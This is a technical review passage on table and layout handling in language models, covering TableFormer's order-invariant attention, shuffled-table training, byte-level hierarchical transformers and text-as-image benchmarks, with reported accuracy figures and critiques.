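Two-dimensional positions make columns easier to find, but the model can still react to the order of the rows. Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *TABLEFORMER*, removed that order completely. They started with TAPAS, an earlier table model based on BERT, and took out its row and column numbers. Positions inside a cell start again from the beginning, so the words in a cell keep their order. The model learns about the table's structure from relations between tokens:

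$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+b_{\phi(i,j)}$$

Here $\phi(i,j)$ is one of 13 relations, such as "same row" or "cell to its column header", and $b$ is a learned number for that relation. Shuffling the rows doesn't change any of these relations, so the attention scores stay the same.

On a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, shuffling rows and columns lowered the accuracy of the smaller TAPAS model from 61.1% to 57.4%. TableFormer scored 66.7% with or without shuffling. Removing only the "same row" relation cut TableFormer's accuracy on the development questions from 62.1% to 32.1%. TableFormer's design increased training time by about 20%.

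Such a model cannot answer "Which fruit is in the third row?" because it gives the same answer for every order of the rows, while the right answer changes. The answer to a question like "What does a pear cost?" is the same in every order, so the invariance only helps. Adding a column of row numbers before shuffling could keep the invariance and still let the model answer questions about row position, because each number would move with its row as part of the content.

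Yang and colleagues say that only 4 of 1,800 questions depended on row order, but that count is probably too low. They found the four by checking 125 questions that TAPAS had answered correctly and TableFormer had not, so they would have missed any order-dependent question that both models got wrong. Dong and colleagues found that order mattered for 3% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, the dataset that Yang and colleagues' questions came from.

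In *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering*, Mouravieff, Piwowarski and Lamprier (2025) compared 120 combinations of table encodings in BART, an older model that reads in both directions and then writes an answer. They trained it to answer database queries on tables of random numbers and also tested it on WikiSQL, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Encoding | Artificial tables | WikiSQL |
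|---|---|---|
| TableFormer's relations, no row or column numbers | 23.1% | 60.5% |
| TAPAS's row and column numbers | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Row and column numbers, with attention limited to the same row or column | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Some of the artificial queries asked for the first one, two or three entries in a column, which a model that ignores order cannot identify. These queries were only one of about ten types, so they explain only part of the gap. TableFormer originally selected cells from the table, while BART has to generate its answer, and the researchers suspect that BART cannot locate the relevant cells without position information.

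They conclude that absolute positions are essential, but some of their own results suggest otherwise. With neither row numbers nor positions across the table, limiting attention to the same row or column raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.6%. (The paper labels these results as WikiSQL, but the figures match the ones it gives elsewhere for the artificial tables.)

In 2D-TPE's tests on a chatbot-style model, limiting attention cut accuracy on HiTab from 66.3% to 22.7%. Li and colleagues blame a mismatch with pretraining, in which every token could attend to all earlier ones. The causal mask tightens the restriction further, because a cell can then use only the cells above it and to its left.

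TableFormer's approach is also hard to transfer to today's chatbots, because their causal mask reveals row order even without position numbers. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives the language model a separate table encoder that is unaffected by row and column order.

### Training on shuffled tables

Training a model on shuffled copies of each table doesn't require a new model design. Yang and colleagues trained TAPAS this way. They measured its accuracy before and after shuffling the test tables, and the share of answers that shuffling changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

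| Shuffled copies of each training table | Original test tables | Shuffled test tables | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 57.4% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 65.1% | 65.0% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 64.3% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 62.4% | 62.2% | 7.0% |

With one copy, the average no longer fell after a shuffle, but almost a tenth of the answers still changed. More copies brought that share down to 7%, but with 16 copies the model became less accurate overall. The researchers think too many versions of the same table confused the model.

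A few shuffled copies gave most of the benefit here, much as training on documents in random order helped Vicuna-7B. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* argues that training on enough shuffled copies to make a model insensitive to order takes too much computation and encourages overfitting. That is a fair objection to aiming for complete insensitivity, since even a small table has too many orders to cover.

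*Language Modeling on Tabular Data* (2024) describes earlier models for single rows that were trained with shuffled columns so that they wouldn't learn false patterns from column order. Shuffled training has the same drawback as an order-blind design if it includes questions about position and their answers aren't updated to match the new order.

### Building words from bytes

None of these methods helps when a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tokenizer with two small networks. The first reads each word's bytes in both directions and turns them into a single vector. A large causal model then processes the word vectors, and the second small network spells out the next word byte by byte.

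Swapping two letters in the middle of a word changes the bytes, but the large model still receives one vector for that word.

The researchers trained this design and a tokenizer-based model from scratch on the same data at three sizes, with the same amount of computation for each. The two did about equally well on most standard tests. The researchers also reordered, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of the prompts, or put everything in capitals. The byte-based model lost less accuracy every time, and capitals lowered the tokenizer-based model's accuracy by three times as much. Given "THE QUICK BROWN FOX", the byte-based model continued with the lazy dog, while the tokenizer-based model wrote "by John Updike".

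At the largest size, the comparison is slightly uneven because the main part of the byte-based model alone has 9.2 billion parameters, while the other model has 7.0 billion in total. But size is unlikely to be the main reason the byte-based model was more robust, because it was also more robust at the smallest size, where both models have about 1.1 billion parameters.

These changes were milder than the full shuffles that Zhuo and colleagues used. The design also splits text at whitespace, including line breaks, so the word "dull" written vertically would reach the large model as four one-letter words. The design might even do worse than an ordinary model on such text. Neitemeier and colleagues say that code, mathematics and languages such as Chinese may need a different splitting rule, and they report promising results with one based on the Unicode standard.

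### Text as an image

An image keeps the layout that flattening loses. The model's image encoder cuts the image into small patches, each with a row and a column. *2D Rotary Position Embedding for Scene Text Recognition with Transformers* (2026) applies the two-part rotary formula to these patches, so attention depends on how far apart they are in each direction. In a neatly aligned table, a price is directly below the "price" header, however long the names in the first column are. This is probably one reason the image model of Lo and colleagues was so much better at transposing large matrices.

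But the model now has to read the characters as well. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images. The table shows results for some of these models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In the third column, the problem was an image and the instruction was text. In the last, the model transcribed the image and then answered from its transcript.

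| Model | Text | All in the image | Instruction as text | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% |

Misreading the images cannot explain these scores. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the instruction was inside the image and 4.5% when it was outside, though it had to read the same problem both times. Qwen3-VL-8B solved nearly every problem when working from its own transcript. Sun and colleagues found that most models skipped the calculation when responding to images, and their answers were 8.6 to 85 times shorter.

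Two open models were at least as accurate on images as on text after being fine-tuned on the images paired with the models' own reasoning from the text version. Transcribing the image before answering needs no training, but it takes two passes and greatly reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy.

*VISTA-Bench* (2026) also found that accuracy across 18 models averaged 15.2 points lower when text-only questions were shown as images. For one strong model, the gap was 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 with 9-point type and 9.2 with brush-style handwriting. Converting the images back to text did not remove the gap, although it brought several models' accuracy back up in the GSM8K test.

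Images of real pages gave better results than specially made images. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with text and 77.3% with images of the pages, and the four other models tested also improved. Sun and colleagues think this is because models see many such pages in training. However, they converted only the relevant pages to images. If the text version included the whole paper, some of the gain may come from the models having less to search.

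These comparisons mostly measure how much worse models do with images than with text, because the layout of an arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice question carries little information. For the main Qasper results, the researchers removed questions that depended on tables and figures to make the comparison fair, but a picture of the page should help most on those questions.
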